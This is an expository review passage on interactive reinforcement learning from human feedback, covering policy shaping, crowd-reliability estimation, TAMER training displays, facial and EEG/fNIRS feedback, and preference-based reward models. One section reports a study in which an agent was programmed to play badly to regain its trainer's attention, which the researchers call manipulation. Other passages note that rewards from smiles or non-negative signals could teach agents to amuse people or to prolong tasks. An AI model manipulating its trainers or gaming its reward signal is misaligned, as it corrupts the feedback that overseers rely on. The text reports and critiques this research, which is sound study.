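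Setting C too high is more dangerous in principle. At C = 1, an action with one more "wrong" label than "right" has a probability of 0, and multiplying by the agent's own estimate cannot raise it. Assuming perfect feedback made learning faster in these two games, but the researchers warned that it could lead to a worse final policy, especially when labels are rare. The accuracy of advice matters in other designs too. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), which used artificial trainers, reports that more accurate advice helped but that more frequent advice did not necessarily help.

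Real people are harder to describe with one number, but Advise still worked with them in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015). Twenty-six volunteers labelled actions in videos of Pac-Man, and the researchers set C to 0.7 for everyone. On two boards, agents without feedback averaged 426 and 354 points over 1,000 games. Labels from a simulated expert raised the averages to 444 and 372, and labels from the volunteers raised them to 462 and 413.

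The people did better because the simulated expert had only one way to win and marked the others as wrong. This is a weakness of assuming one best action, and it suggests that tests with simulated trainers can underestimate human trainers. However, the volunteers watched recordings, so the experiment left out the delays and changing standards of live training.

The volunteers stayed silent about 30 per cent of the time. Counting silence as "right" improved learning, even when volunteers had been told that Pac-Man would treat silence as criticism. This may be partly because the recorded actions were better than random ones, which would also explain why labelling every action "right" worked better than labelling every action "wrong".

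### Estimating the reliability of a crowd

With several trainers, a designer would need a separate C for each. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimated these values during learning. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that turning left is best, and a trainer has approved of that move three times and disapproved once. The expected number of correct labels is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 out of 4, so the new estimate of C is 0.7. The program uses this estimate to recalculate how likely left is to be best, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. It then averages C over the situations the agent meets.

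The researchers tested this in Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, who were right between 20 and 90 per cent of the time. The estimates converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than one with C fixed at 0.8 for every trainer. Once the program has estimated that a trainer is usually wrong, it can treat each of their labels as evidence for the opposite. With C at 0.2, two "wrong" labels give a Δ of −2 and a probability of 0.94 that the action is right, the same as two "right" labels from a trainer with C at 0.8.

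In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) also had the agent request labels after each episode for the actions it was least sure about. The program keeps a range of plausible values of C for each trainer, so that a few early labels do not fix the estimate. In their Pac-Man tests, estimating C protected the agent when the designer's guess would have been wrong, although an agent given the correct value did better.

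Choosing questions rather than asking them at random helped most where there were few ways to succeed. In the game Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a grid without falling through holes in the ice. Chosen questions were hardly better than random ones on an easy map, but in a maze they raised the overall learning score from 19.1 to 26.4. Erskine and colleagues suggest that on open maps the agent is often unsure which of several good actions is best, and learns little from asking about them.

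They also tested the method on a medical simulator, where the agent had to choose insulin doses for virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The results show the share of time that blood glucose stayed in the target range during training:

| Virtual patient | No feedback | Random questions | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
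| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Feedback of any kind made more difference than choosing which questions to ask. But the researchers simulated the trainers, taking correct answers from an existing dosing program and adding errors to imitate trainers of different quality. The experiment shows that the method can extract good advice from noisy labels, but it does not show whether a crowd of people could give such advice about insulin.

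The method also stores separate label counts for every state and action, which is impossible in a large task. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that predicts whether an action is right. Their version matched or beat the alternatives on average in simulation.

Estimating C has a less obvious drawback. The agent estimates a trainer's reliability partly from its own experience, which depends on the programmed reward. If that reward fails to penalize something harmful, a trainer who correctly objects to it will look unreliable and lose influence. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that whoever oversees the system should treat a low estimate of C as a reason to check the reward as well as the trainer.

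## Agents that show trainers what they have learned

Trainers change their feedback in response to the agent. Kermitbot's trainers punished more when the robot was far-sighted and went round in circles. But trainers usually have to guess what an agent has learned by watching it act, and they can guess wrong. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) showed nine people recordings of a Q-learning agent crossing a frozen lake. One interpretation from the viewers was that the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. The viewers could not give feedback, so the study does not show how such mistakes affect training.

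An agent that shows what it has learned might prevent some training failures. Sophie the kitchen robot did this by glancing at the objects it was considering. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) tested two displays for a TAMER agent playing Tetris.

### Two bar graphs above a Tetris board

The researchers recruited 70 people online and analysed the 51 who trained an agent properly. Participants could train as often as they liked for seven days. One group used the ordinary TAMER interface, another saw a bar graph of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, and a third saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty about each placement. All three groups used the same learning algorithm, which used neither measure, so the graphs could affect the agent's play only by changing how people trained it.

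The uncertainty score depended on how closely the current board resembled boards for which the agent had already received feedback:

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the three most similar of those boards, measured across 46 features. If they are 10, 20 and 30, U is 16. When the trainer presses either key, the current board joins the list at a distance of 0, and U falls to 0.30 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 = 6. A mistaken judgement lowers the bar as much as a correct one. The researchers chose a simple measure that they expected to draw as much feedback as possible.

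| | No display | Past performance | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Extra training time, compared with no display | – | 220% | 128% |
| Extra key presses, compared with no display | – | 165% | 390% |
| Mean lines cleared per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Both displays significantly increased the number of key presses. The differences in lines cleared were not significant (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24, one-tailed), and with groups this small, either could be chance. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the performance display improved the agents' play and the uncertainty display harmed it. People who saw the uncertainty graph pressed the keys almost five times as often as the control group, but their agents showed no sign of playing better.

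### Why extra feedback may not help

Much of the extra feedback came too late to help the agents much. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), a longer account of the experiment, reports that the agents made nearly all their progress in the first 600 placements. Everyone in the control group had stopped training by about 2,800 placements, while some people with displays continued for thousands more.

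The displays may also have changed which placements people commented on. TAMER fits its reward model to the examples it receives, so the influence of each kind of placement is roughly

how often the agent makes it × how often the trainer responds to it

The agent's policy determines the first factor, and a display can change the second. After the early games, trainers who saw the uncertainty graph responded to a wider range of boards, including many with a stack that was high in the middle and low at the sides. Within this group, trainers whose feedback was more concentrated had better agents.

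Li and colleagues suspected that some people were pressing keys just to shrink the uncertainty bar. To test this, they took the control group's recorded feedback, added a random reward or punishment with probability ε to each placement that had received none, and trained new agents on the result. With ε at 0.25, the new agents' average uncertainty and final performance came close to those of the uncertainty group's agents. After the first 400 placements, an ε of 0.5 matched the uncertainty better, as if trainers had paid more attention to the bar once the agent stopped improving.

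Random rewards and punishments cancel out on average, but TAMER adjusts its weights after each one, so they still add noise. The simulation shows that careless key presses could produce the lower score, but not that people made them, and the researchers chose the value of ε that fitted best. In the uncertainty group, people who rated themselves as more empathetic trained worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). That would fit trainers pressing keys to help an agent that looked unsure, but it was one of 24 correlations the researchers tested.

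The researchers summed up their findings with a maxim from management, "you get what you measure". The number of lines cleared is fairly safe to show a trainer because the trainer's goal is to increase it. The uncertainty score is riskier to show because a trainer can reduce it without teaching the agent anything useful.

### Critics and teachers

Knox, Glass and colleagues had already tried to influence trainers in *How humans teach agents* (2012), first by changing what the trainers believed and then by changing how the agent behaved. In the first experiment, 27 students knew that they were teaching a Tetris agent. Another 30 thought they were only critiquing a recording of an agent learning, but the agent was learning from them. Some of the researchers expected the teachers to stop giving feedback once the agent played fairly well, while others expected them to be more attentive than the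 critics.

The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. For each measure, a Bayesian analysis under the researchers' default assumptions found that "no difference" was more than four times as probable as a difference. The researchers concluded that designers do not need to deceive trainers to get good feedback.

The result is also relevant to what people mean by a reward. The critics were responding to a recording, which incentives cannot influence, so they must have been judging the moves. An agent could learn as much from their judgements as from the teachers' feedback. However, the experiment did not test what the teachers meant, and TAMER might have learned equally well even if they meant something different.

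The critics also gave more reward than punishment. They had no learner to encourage, so a wish to motivate the agent cannot be the only cause of reward positivity. Many of the agents became quite good, so they may have deserved some of the praise.

### Agents that misbehave when feedback drops

In the second experiment, 79 students trained one of three kinds of agent. The greedy agent was an ordinary TAMER agent. The reactive agent made worse moves when its trainer's feedback became less frequent. The yoked agent also made bad moves, but their timing was set by the feedback record of a trainer in the reactive group and was unrelated to its own trainer's attention.

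The reactive agent measured recent feedback with two running totals:

a ← 0.2a + 1 if the trainer responded, or 0.2a if not

b ← 0.2b + 1

The frequency was a/b. It was 1 for someone who had responded to every placement for a while. Ignoring one placement reduced it to 0.2, and ignoring two to 0.04. The agent then chose at random from five moves: the best, the second best, one a quarter of the way down its ranking, one halfway down, and the worst. Lower frequencies generally made the worse moves more likely.

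Knox and colleagues hoped that the deliberate bad moves would draw more feedback and so produce better agents. But the greedy agents learned to play significantly better than the reactive agents (p = 0.015) and the yoked agents (p = 0.024). The researchers had switched off the deliberate bad moves for this test, so the difference came from what the agents had learned. Across all the trainers they analysed, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups.

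The researchers then looked only at trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines a game, because a deliberately bad move stands out only if the agent usually plays well. Among these trainers, the reactive group gave the most feedback, but its lead over the greedy group was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The selection also kept 16 of the 19 people in the greedy group but only ten of the 30 in each of the other groups, partly because removing a trainer also meant removing their match. Trainers who succeeded with a misbehaving agent may already have been unusually attentive, so the evidence does not fully support the paper's claim to have shown that misbehaviour makes a teacher pay more attention.

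The agents may have played worse because the bad moves taught them to tell mediocre placements from terrible ones, when they needed to tell the best from the second best. The model was a weighted sum of features, so fitting the bad moves more closely may have made it less accurate about good ones. Alternatively, the misbehaviour may have annoyed the trainers and made their feedback worse. Knox and colleagues suggested relabelling the same moves with a fixed feedback function to separate the two explanations.

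In reinforcement learning, "exploitation" means choosing the action that currently looks best, and "exploration" means trying other actions to learn more about them. The researchers argued that the reactive agent's bad moves, made to attract feedback from its trainer, are neither. They thought "manipulation" was a less speculative description of these moves than a message to the trainer or a punishment for inattention.

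The researchers had written the rule that made the agent misbehave. The agent had not discovered that misbehaving would get it attention, and it had no model of how its trainer would react. Misbehaving did not help the agent, which learned to play worse. The published comparisons do not measure how much effort or annoyance the misbehaviour caused the trainers. Knox and colleagues warned that an agent able to regain its trainer's attention should not always do so, and suggested that it might ask for help only when it lacked confidence.

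### Leaderboards and fading attention

Competition is a more open way of keeping trainers involved. Li, Hung and colleagues (2014), in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, had 85 Facebook users train Tetris agents. Users who saw a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of their friends and other users trained for longer and gave more feedback, and their agents played better. Another group also received Facebook notifications about their agent's position. The notifications raised the mean training time further but lowered the median, so a few enthusiasts probably accounted for the increase.

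The 2014 report found that the notifications did not improve the agents' play any further. *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2017), the later account of the same study, concludes that the notifications did improve learning. The evidence that the leaderboard helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that the notifications did.

Competition did not stop trainers' attention from fading. In *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016) had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum train an agent to play Infinite Mario, a platform game. Feedback rose at first and then fell steeply, whether or not trainers could see how their agent compared with others. Trainers who could see the comparison gave more feedback in the first 1,000 steps, and their agents performed significantly better (p =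 0.035), with the best trainers benefiting most.

An agent cannot tell from a drop in feedback whether its trainer is satisfied, bored or harder to impress. If trainers compare each action with the agent's usual behaviour, as COACH assumes, they will praise the same move less as the agent improves. When feedback drops, most of the agent's data comes from early in training, when the trainer was fresh and the agent was a beginner. The agent gets little feedback on the mistakes it makes once it is fairly good, and the trainer may have judged those by a stricter standard.

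### Asking for feedback or waiting for it

If trainers stop volunteering feedback, the agent can ask for it. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach concepts to a humanoid robot called Simon by arranging paper shapes and labelling them. A "house", for example, was any pink triangle on top of any square. Simon kept a list of the definitions that best fitted the labels so far and asked about arrangements that matched some definitions but not others. If an arrangement matched half the definitions, one answer could eliminate half the list.

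When the robot Simon asked no questions, only six of the 24 people taught it the concept exactly. Simon learned more accurately when it asked a question after every label, only under certain conditions, or only when the teacher invited one. These three versions did not differ significantly. However, everyone taught the version without questions first, and each version involved a different concept, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

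People felt least in control when Simon asked a question after every label. Two-thirds preferred inviting questions to letting Simon decide when to ask. The questions did not save time, because people kept teaching after Simon had learned the concept. Simon needed a way to show them that it had learned it.

Unlike Simon's teachers, who gave the lesson their full attention, the participants in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) had another job to do. They sorted crates in a virtual-reality workshop while a humanoid robot fetched and carried for them. They gave the robot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether it kept enough distance from others. For 21 people, the rating prompt appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. Another 23 could open it whenever they liked. The researchers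 had excluded four others who gave no feedback.

| | System asked | User volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 23 |
| Mean ratings per person | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Mean share of thumbs-up | 93% | 78% |

The prompts brought in more ratings without a detectable increase in mental effort or in the time spent on each rating. But the volunteered ratings matched people's feelings better. Among people who volunteered ratings, those who later reported feeling safer had given a larger share of thumbs-up, while the prompted group showed almost no such relationship. The difference between the groups was credible (1.0 on the model's scale, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.13 to 1.9). Multiplying the averages in the table suggests that volunteers gave about one thumbs-down each and that prompted participants gave fewer, even though they gave more ratings overall.

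The prompts may have come at the wrong moment. Each one appeared as the robot completed a delivery, which could have encouraged a favourable answer, and any uncomfortable encounter might have ended some time earlier. The wording may also have mattered. The robot always stopped before a collision, so people could call the distance "sufficient" even if it had made them uneasy.

Coroiu and colleagues also suggest that volunteered feedback was more sensitive to physical danger, but their evidence is weak because the interval for the difference includes zero. If the model counts a thumbs-up as 1, the estimates are in the opposite direction, with close approaches to the participant reducing approval slightly in the prompted group and hardly at all among volunteers.

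The participants came from the researchers' own institute, and the robot followed a fixed navigation program throughout. The experiment therefore shows that volunteered ratings were more informative about how safe people felt, but not that a robot would learn better from them. A robot learning from such ratings would also have to interpret people's silence, and some trainers may never press a button, like the four people excluded for giving no feedback.

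## Learning from faces, gestures and brain signals

Trainers soon tire of pressing buttons, but they keep reacting to what they see. People scowl at robot vacuum cleaners, for example, without meaning to teach them anything. A machine that could interpret such reactions would get feedback without extra effort from the person. Brain signals might also let people who cannot move or speak train a robot.

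Some studies of implicit feedback only decode recordings, checking whether a person's reactions match what an agent was doing. Others train an agent on such recordings afterwards. In a few, the agent learns while the person watches, and these are the only studies in which people can respond to what it has learned.

### Working out the reward from faces

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a method with two stages. First, people watch an agent do a task whose rewards the designer knows, and their facial reactions are used to train a neural network to predict the reward. Then people watch an agent that has not been given its task's rewards, and the program uses the network to infer those rewards from the viewers' faces.

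The first task was a game called Robotaxi, in which a bus on an 8×8 grid scored +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock and −5 for hitting a parked car. The bus kept switching between targets, so it made many mistakes. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched three episodes each. They started with $12 in poker chips, and the researchers added or removed chips according to the bus's score so that participants would want it to succeed. The researchers told participants that their reactions were being recorded for research, but not that an agent might learn from those reactions.

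Reactions began anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event, when people could see it coming, to 3.6 seconds after it. TAMER handles delay by dividing each signal among earlier actions. Cui and colleagues instead gave the network a stretch of video for each event and used an automatic search to choose its length. The best stretch started at the event and ended after it, so each prediction came after a fixed delay and left out earlier signs of anticipation.

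Six of the researchers tested whether faces contained enough information by watching the participants' reactions beside a disguised version of the game and trying to rank the three objects by reward. They scored their rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guessing. A ranking that puts one of the three pairs of objects in the wrong order scores 1/3. The researchers averaged 0.21, and only the best, who scored 0.57, did significantly better than guessing. The network also beat guessing on new episodes with the same 17 people (p = 0.0024).

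The second stage treats each reaction as evidence. Suppose the bus hits an unknown object and the network, looking at the observer's face, gives probabilities of 0.2 for a reward of 6, 0.3 for −1 and 0.5 for −5. If all rankings were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this object costs 5 rises from 0.33 to 0.5. A second identical reaction raises it to

0.5² / (0.2² + 0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.66

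The agent then plans for the most probable ranking, so it gains nothing by going in circles to get more smiles. But the designer has to list the possible rewards and the objects they might belong to.

Cui and colleagues tested this live with ten new observers. Nine of the ten agents finished with a positive score, and seven ended up favouring a ranking that led to the best behaviour. Because of the pandemic, the researchers had to recruit friends and run the sessions at home, without pay or a practice game, which probably made the observers' reactions less informative.

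They also tested the network on a different task, in which a robot arm sorted drinks cans from other rubbish. Fourteen of the original participants watched recorded movements replayed on the real robot. When the researchers averaged the network's scores across observers, its ranking of eight movements agreed fairly well with the true one (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). The robot did not learn from these scores. The network had already been trained on these people's faces, so the result shows transfer to a new task but not to new people.

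The researchers also trained versions of the network to predict an action's advantage, the quantity COACH assumes a trainer reports, but these did no better than always predicting the average. This may be because two neighbouring moments look almost the same on video even when the agent's actions have very different advantages.

### Faces in front of a video game

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, used recordings of the Amsterdam museum visitors who had trained the Infinite Mario agent, leaving 498 trainers after exclusions. They had told some trainers that happy and sad expressions would train the agent in addition to the keys, although only the keys did. Some trainers also saw a leaderboard.

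A neural network looked at the two seconds of video around each key press and predicted whether the press was a reward or a punishment. The researchers tested it on people it had not seen before:

| Condition | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% |
| Told to use expressions | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Leaderboard and told to use expressions | 78% |

Guessing would have been right about 50 per cent of the time. Trainers moved their faces more when they had a leaderboard or were told to use facial expressions, which probably made the predictions easier. But exaggerating a smile for the agent is deliberate feedback, which takes effort. The network's task was also easier than it would be with a live agent, because the key presses showed when the trainer had an opinion.

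Li and colleagues then trained new agents on the recorded games, replacing each key press with the network's prediction. In the first three conditions, these agents did only slightly better than agents trained on random feedback. In the fourth, they reached a game score of about 10, compared with about 20 for agents that received the correct sign of every press. Both scores were low, since finishing a level was worth 100 points. The experiment suggests that an agent can learn something from faces alone, but these agents learned from recordings rather than from a trainer watching them live.

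### How EEG detects a perceived mistake

When people notice a mistake, whether their own or a machine's, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential. Electroencephalography (EEG) can record it through electrodes on the scalp. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* describes a negative peak about 80 to 300 milliseconds after the mistake and a positive peak at about 200 to 500 milliseconds.

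Both peaks are clear in an average over many mistakes, but a robot needs feedback on the move it has just made. In a single recording, other brain activity and electrical noise can hide the response. A decoding program therefore filters the signal, extracts the short segment after each move, and compares the segment's shape with examples recorded when a robot was programmed to make mistakes.

In *Errare machinale est* (2014), Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán cited more than a decade of evidence that programs can detect these responses in single trials. In *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (2026), Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy reviewed 13 articles and found average detection accuracies from 54 to 87.2 per cent. The lowest figure came from a test with only two people. All the experiments took place in laboratories.

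### Why most error flags can be false

Suppose a decoder is right 75 per cent of the time, both when the robot makes a mistake and when it doesn't, and 10 per cent of the robot's actions are mistakes. Over 1,000 actions, it does the following:

| | Flagged as a mistake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual mistakes | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Correct actions | 225 | 675 | 900 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

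Of the 300 flags, 225 are false alarms, because correct actions are nine times as common as mistakes and the decoder misclassifies the same proportion of each. Plain accuracy can hide this problem, since a decoder that never flagged anything would be right 90 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on mistakes and on correct actions. A decoder that never flagged anything would have a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent.

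In most of the experiments in Achanccaray and colleagues' review, researchers set the robot to make mistakes in 20 to 35 per cent of trials. At an error rate of 30 per cent, the same decoder's flags would be right 56 per cent of the time. A competent robot makes fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the flags would be false, and that share would grow as the robot learned.

This would make the decoder a poor emergency stop, but a learning agent can average over many flags. If the agent tries a correct action 20 times and a wrong one 20 times, the decoder should flag the correct action about five times and the wrong one about 15. Averaging helps only if the decoder's errors are random. If an unusual but correct move always produces a flag, the agent will learn to avoid that move.

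### A robot that learned the meaning of gestures

Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, used error-related potentials, recorded by EEG from people watching live, as a robot arm's only reward. These people also gave the arm commands with hand gestures, and it had to learn whether each gesture meant to move left, right or forward.

The robot received a reward of 1 if the decoder found no sign of a mistake and 0 if it did. Each attempt ended after one movement, so there were no later rewards to account for and the robot could not get stuck in a loop. To make positive rewards more reliable, the program checked two overlapping periods of EEG and gave a 1 only if neither contained an error response.

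Seven people controlled a simulated arm for 90 movements each, and seven used gestures they chose themselves to control a real arm for 60 movements each. The researchers had first trained each person's decoder while that person watched a robot make mistakes 11 per cent of the time.

| | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder's balanced accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Range between people | 84–99% | 73–98% |
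| Correct robot movements | 89% | 92% |

With the simulated arm, the robot made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first. However, the researchers had already given it examples of another person's gestures with perfect feedback. When they left these out for one participant, learning was still stable.

The real arm made only 34 mistakes across seven people, so the individual detection rates are rough. The decoder caught three of six mistakes for one person and four of seven for another. Its published success rates imply about 28 correct flags and 28 false alarms in total, so about half of its flags were wrong despite a balanced accuracy of 90 per cent. These errors were tolerable because the robot had only three movements to choose from and repeated them many times.

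Other researchers have used the same signals to help people control artificial limbs. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2015), a device tried movements and learned which ones were right from the user's brain responses. Users did not have to control every movement by deliberately changing their brain activity. The method worked with three devices and several targets.

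### Training on recorded brain waves

A designer needs examples of mistakes to train a decoder. If those examples must come from the task the agent is about to learn, the designer must already know which actions are wrong. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by training a decoder on one simple grid game and using it on another. Five people watched an agent make one move every 1.5 seconds.

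The researchers recorded people's brain responses to prepared demonstrations before the agent started learning, then turned those responses into an extra reward. This made learning 2.25 times as fast and reduced the number of human labels needed by about three-quarters. Collecting the labels first spares people hours of watching, but it also means they can't react to the new agent's mistakes.

Some later experiments are further from live training than their descriptions of "real-time" feedback suggest. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Suzie Kim (2025) trained a simulated robot arm with EEG from 12 people, but the signals came from a public dataset recorded while they watched a real robot, not the simulated arm. A replayed recording can provide information about the arm's latest move only if a program matches it to that move, which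 requires some other way of judging the move. Such an experiment can test how well an agent learns despite a noisy decoder, but not whether people would object to what the agent does.

The way the program turns a brain response into a number matters too. Suzie Kim's formula was

reward = 1 − p

where p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the person perceived a mistake. This reward is never negative. If p is 0.2 at each step of a harmless movement, the robot earns 0.8 every time, which could encourage it to keep moving instead of finishing unless the task's own rewards outweigh this. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, which used the same dataset, replaces the 1 with 0.5, so an uncertain prediction earns nothing. The harmless step still earns 0.3.

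In that study, the best weight for the brain signals raised the robot's success rate from 22 to 37 per cent, but the highest weight cut it to 14 per cent. The researchers attributed the drop to noise in the decoded signals. Rewarding every harmless step could also have contributed, much as generous praise did with Kermitbot.

*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) describes a way to train an agent without anyone wearing an EEG cap during its training. A network first learns to predict people's brain responses from images of driving scenes, and its predictions then form part of a simulated car's reward. As in TAMER, the agent learns from a model of the person. This model can respond before an accident, whereas an error-related potential occurs only after something has gone wrong.

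### Blood flow in the front of the brain

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy, or fNIRS, measures changes in blood flow by shining infrared light through the forehead. It tolerates movement better than EEG and locates activity more precisely. But the response takes about five to seven seconds to appear, and a robot may have made many moves by then.

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 25 people who watched or controlled an agent, depending on the condition. The tasks were moving a block with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft and flying a bird between pipes. The researchers then trained programs to predict from the recordings how well the agent was performing.

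They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of a program's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. The average was 0.67 for telling good behaviour from bad, and 0.46 for telling good, poor and very bad behaviour apart. These figures come from people whose data the program had already seen. The scores below show the range across the six combinations of task and role:

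| | Chance | Familiar people | New people | New people after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.50 | 0.61–0.72 | 0.44–0.54 | 0.52–0.57 |
| Three levels | 0.33 | 0.35–0.51 | 0.26–0.33 | 0.35–0.51 |

Without calibration, predictions for new people were near or below chance. Calibration used about a fifth of the new person's data and raised the scores above chance, but they remained low for two levels. The scores for people whose data was used in training may also be too high. The program cut each recording into overlapping periods, so if neighbouring periods were split between the training and test data, some of the same brain activity appeared in both.

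No agent learned anything in that study. A follow-up by Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026), used brain recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot arm. The comparison agent received the same recorded robot moves without the brain signals, so any difference had to come from how the program used those signals.

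Adding the decoded signal to the agent's Q-values helped most, while adding it to the reward made little or no difference. Knox and Stone had also found that reward shaping was the weakest of their methods. When Santaniello and colleagues deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, the benefit shrank, which is good evidence that the brain data was responsible. The signal helped only early in training. The participants never saw the agent that learned from them, and live training with fNIRS has not yet been done.

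### Surprise, amusement or approval

Smiles were among the most common reactions to Robotaxi, but they were no more likely with good events than with bad ones. Frowns and nods were more informative. People may smile because a crash is funny or because they are frustrated, so a system that counts every smile as a reward could teach an agent to amuse people.

Brain responses are ambiguous too. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* describes the P300, a positive peak about 300 milliseconds after an event that reflects surprise and attention and is larger for rarer events. When only one movement in nine is a mistake, as in Kim and colleagues' training sessions, a decoder may learn to detect rare events as well as errors. Researchers could separate the two by including some rare but correct movements.

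If surprise is part of the signal, the same action will produce a different response as the observer's expectations change. A clumsy robot's first success might produce the same response as an error, and a mistake it makes every time might produce almost none. The signal would then be closer to feedback on the agent's current behaviour than to a fixed reward but, unlike in COACH, a better action would not necessarily produce a positive signal. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for changing expectations.

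The fNIRS programs have a different problem, because their labels describe the agent's performance and not the person's opinion of it. The researchers computed the labels by comparing the agent with nearly optimal policies, so someone who liked a slow, careful landing might disagree with the labels. When participants controlled the agent themselves, the programs might also have detected how hard the participants were working.

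These signals also require people to pay attention, and watching can be tiring even when there is no button to press. Some of Santaniello and colleagues' participants called watching the agents "boring". Achanccaray and colleagues cite one study in which boredom weakened error-related potentials and another in which a demanding second task weakened them.

### Consent to an involuntary signal

People choose when to press a feedback button, but they have much less control over a frown and almost none over a brain response. Telling them exactly how a system will use their reactions may change those reactions, as it did with Li and colleagues' trainers. Cui and colleagues therefore kept their purpose vague during the sessions and explained it afterwards, which is easier to justify in a short experiment than in a product people use every day.

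Consent to being recorded also doesn't cover everything someone might do with the recording. Santaniello and colleagues asked participants separately for permission to release their brain data, and refusal was one reason for excluding someone. Cui and colleagues warn that a company could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without permission, then use them to infer sensitive beliefs or make the messages more persuasive. A network that learns which objects a taxi should avoid could also learn which arguments persuade the person watching.

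## Comparing clips instead of scoring live behaviour

Reading people's faces or brain activity saves them from pressing buttons, but they still have to watch the agent. That is impractical in deep reinforcement learning, where an agent with a large neural network may practise for hundreds or thousands of hours. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead showed people pairs of short clips from the agent's practice and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, and the agent practised on the model's rewards without anyone watching.

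### From a choice to a reward

Three processes ran at the same time. The agent practised, trying to maximise predicted reward. A program cut one- to two-second clips from this practice and sent them to a person in pairs. The reward model adjusted to fit the person's choices. People could also call a tie or say they couldn't tell, and the program then discarded the pair.

The model predicts a reward for every step. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips, the predicted probability that the person will choose clip 1 is

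P(clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

If the two sums are equal, the probability is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as clip 1's sum rises further above clip 2's. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose each clip has three steps. The model predicts a reward of 0.5 for each step of clip 1, a total of 1.5, and rewards of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for the steps of clip 2, a total of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model gives clip 1 a 0.73 probability of being chosen. The person chooses clip 2. Training reduces the loss, −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the chosen clip. Here the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. If every step has its own adjustable reward and the learning rate is 0.1, one update adds 0.073 to each reward in clip 2 and subtracts 0.073 from each reward in clip 1. This raises the probability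 of clip 2 from 0.27 to 0.36.

Each comparison changes the predicted reward for every step in a clip by the same amount, even if the person was thinking of a single moment. The credit assignment problem therefore remains, but is confined to a second or two of behaviour. Only further comparisons, in which the same moments appear in other clips, can show which moments mattered.

People also press the wrong key sometimes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random. This limits how much a single mistake affects the reward model. If the total predicted rewards of two clips differ by 10 and the person picks the lower clip, the loss is 10 without this allowance and about 3 with it. They trained three reward models on different samples of the choices, averaged their predictions, and asked people about the pairs on which those predictions differed most. In some tasks, choosing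 pairs this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

The agent treated the model's output as ordinary reward, with a discount factor (γ) of 0.995 for simulated robots and 0.99 for video games. It therefore summed rewards based on people's judgements over the long term, as Cobot had done with its rewards, whereas a TAMER agent would have used those judgements only to choose its next action.

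### What the agents learned

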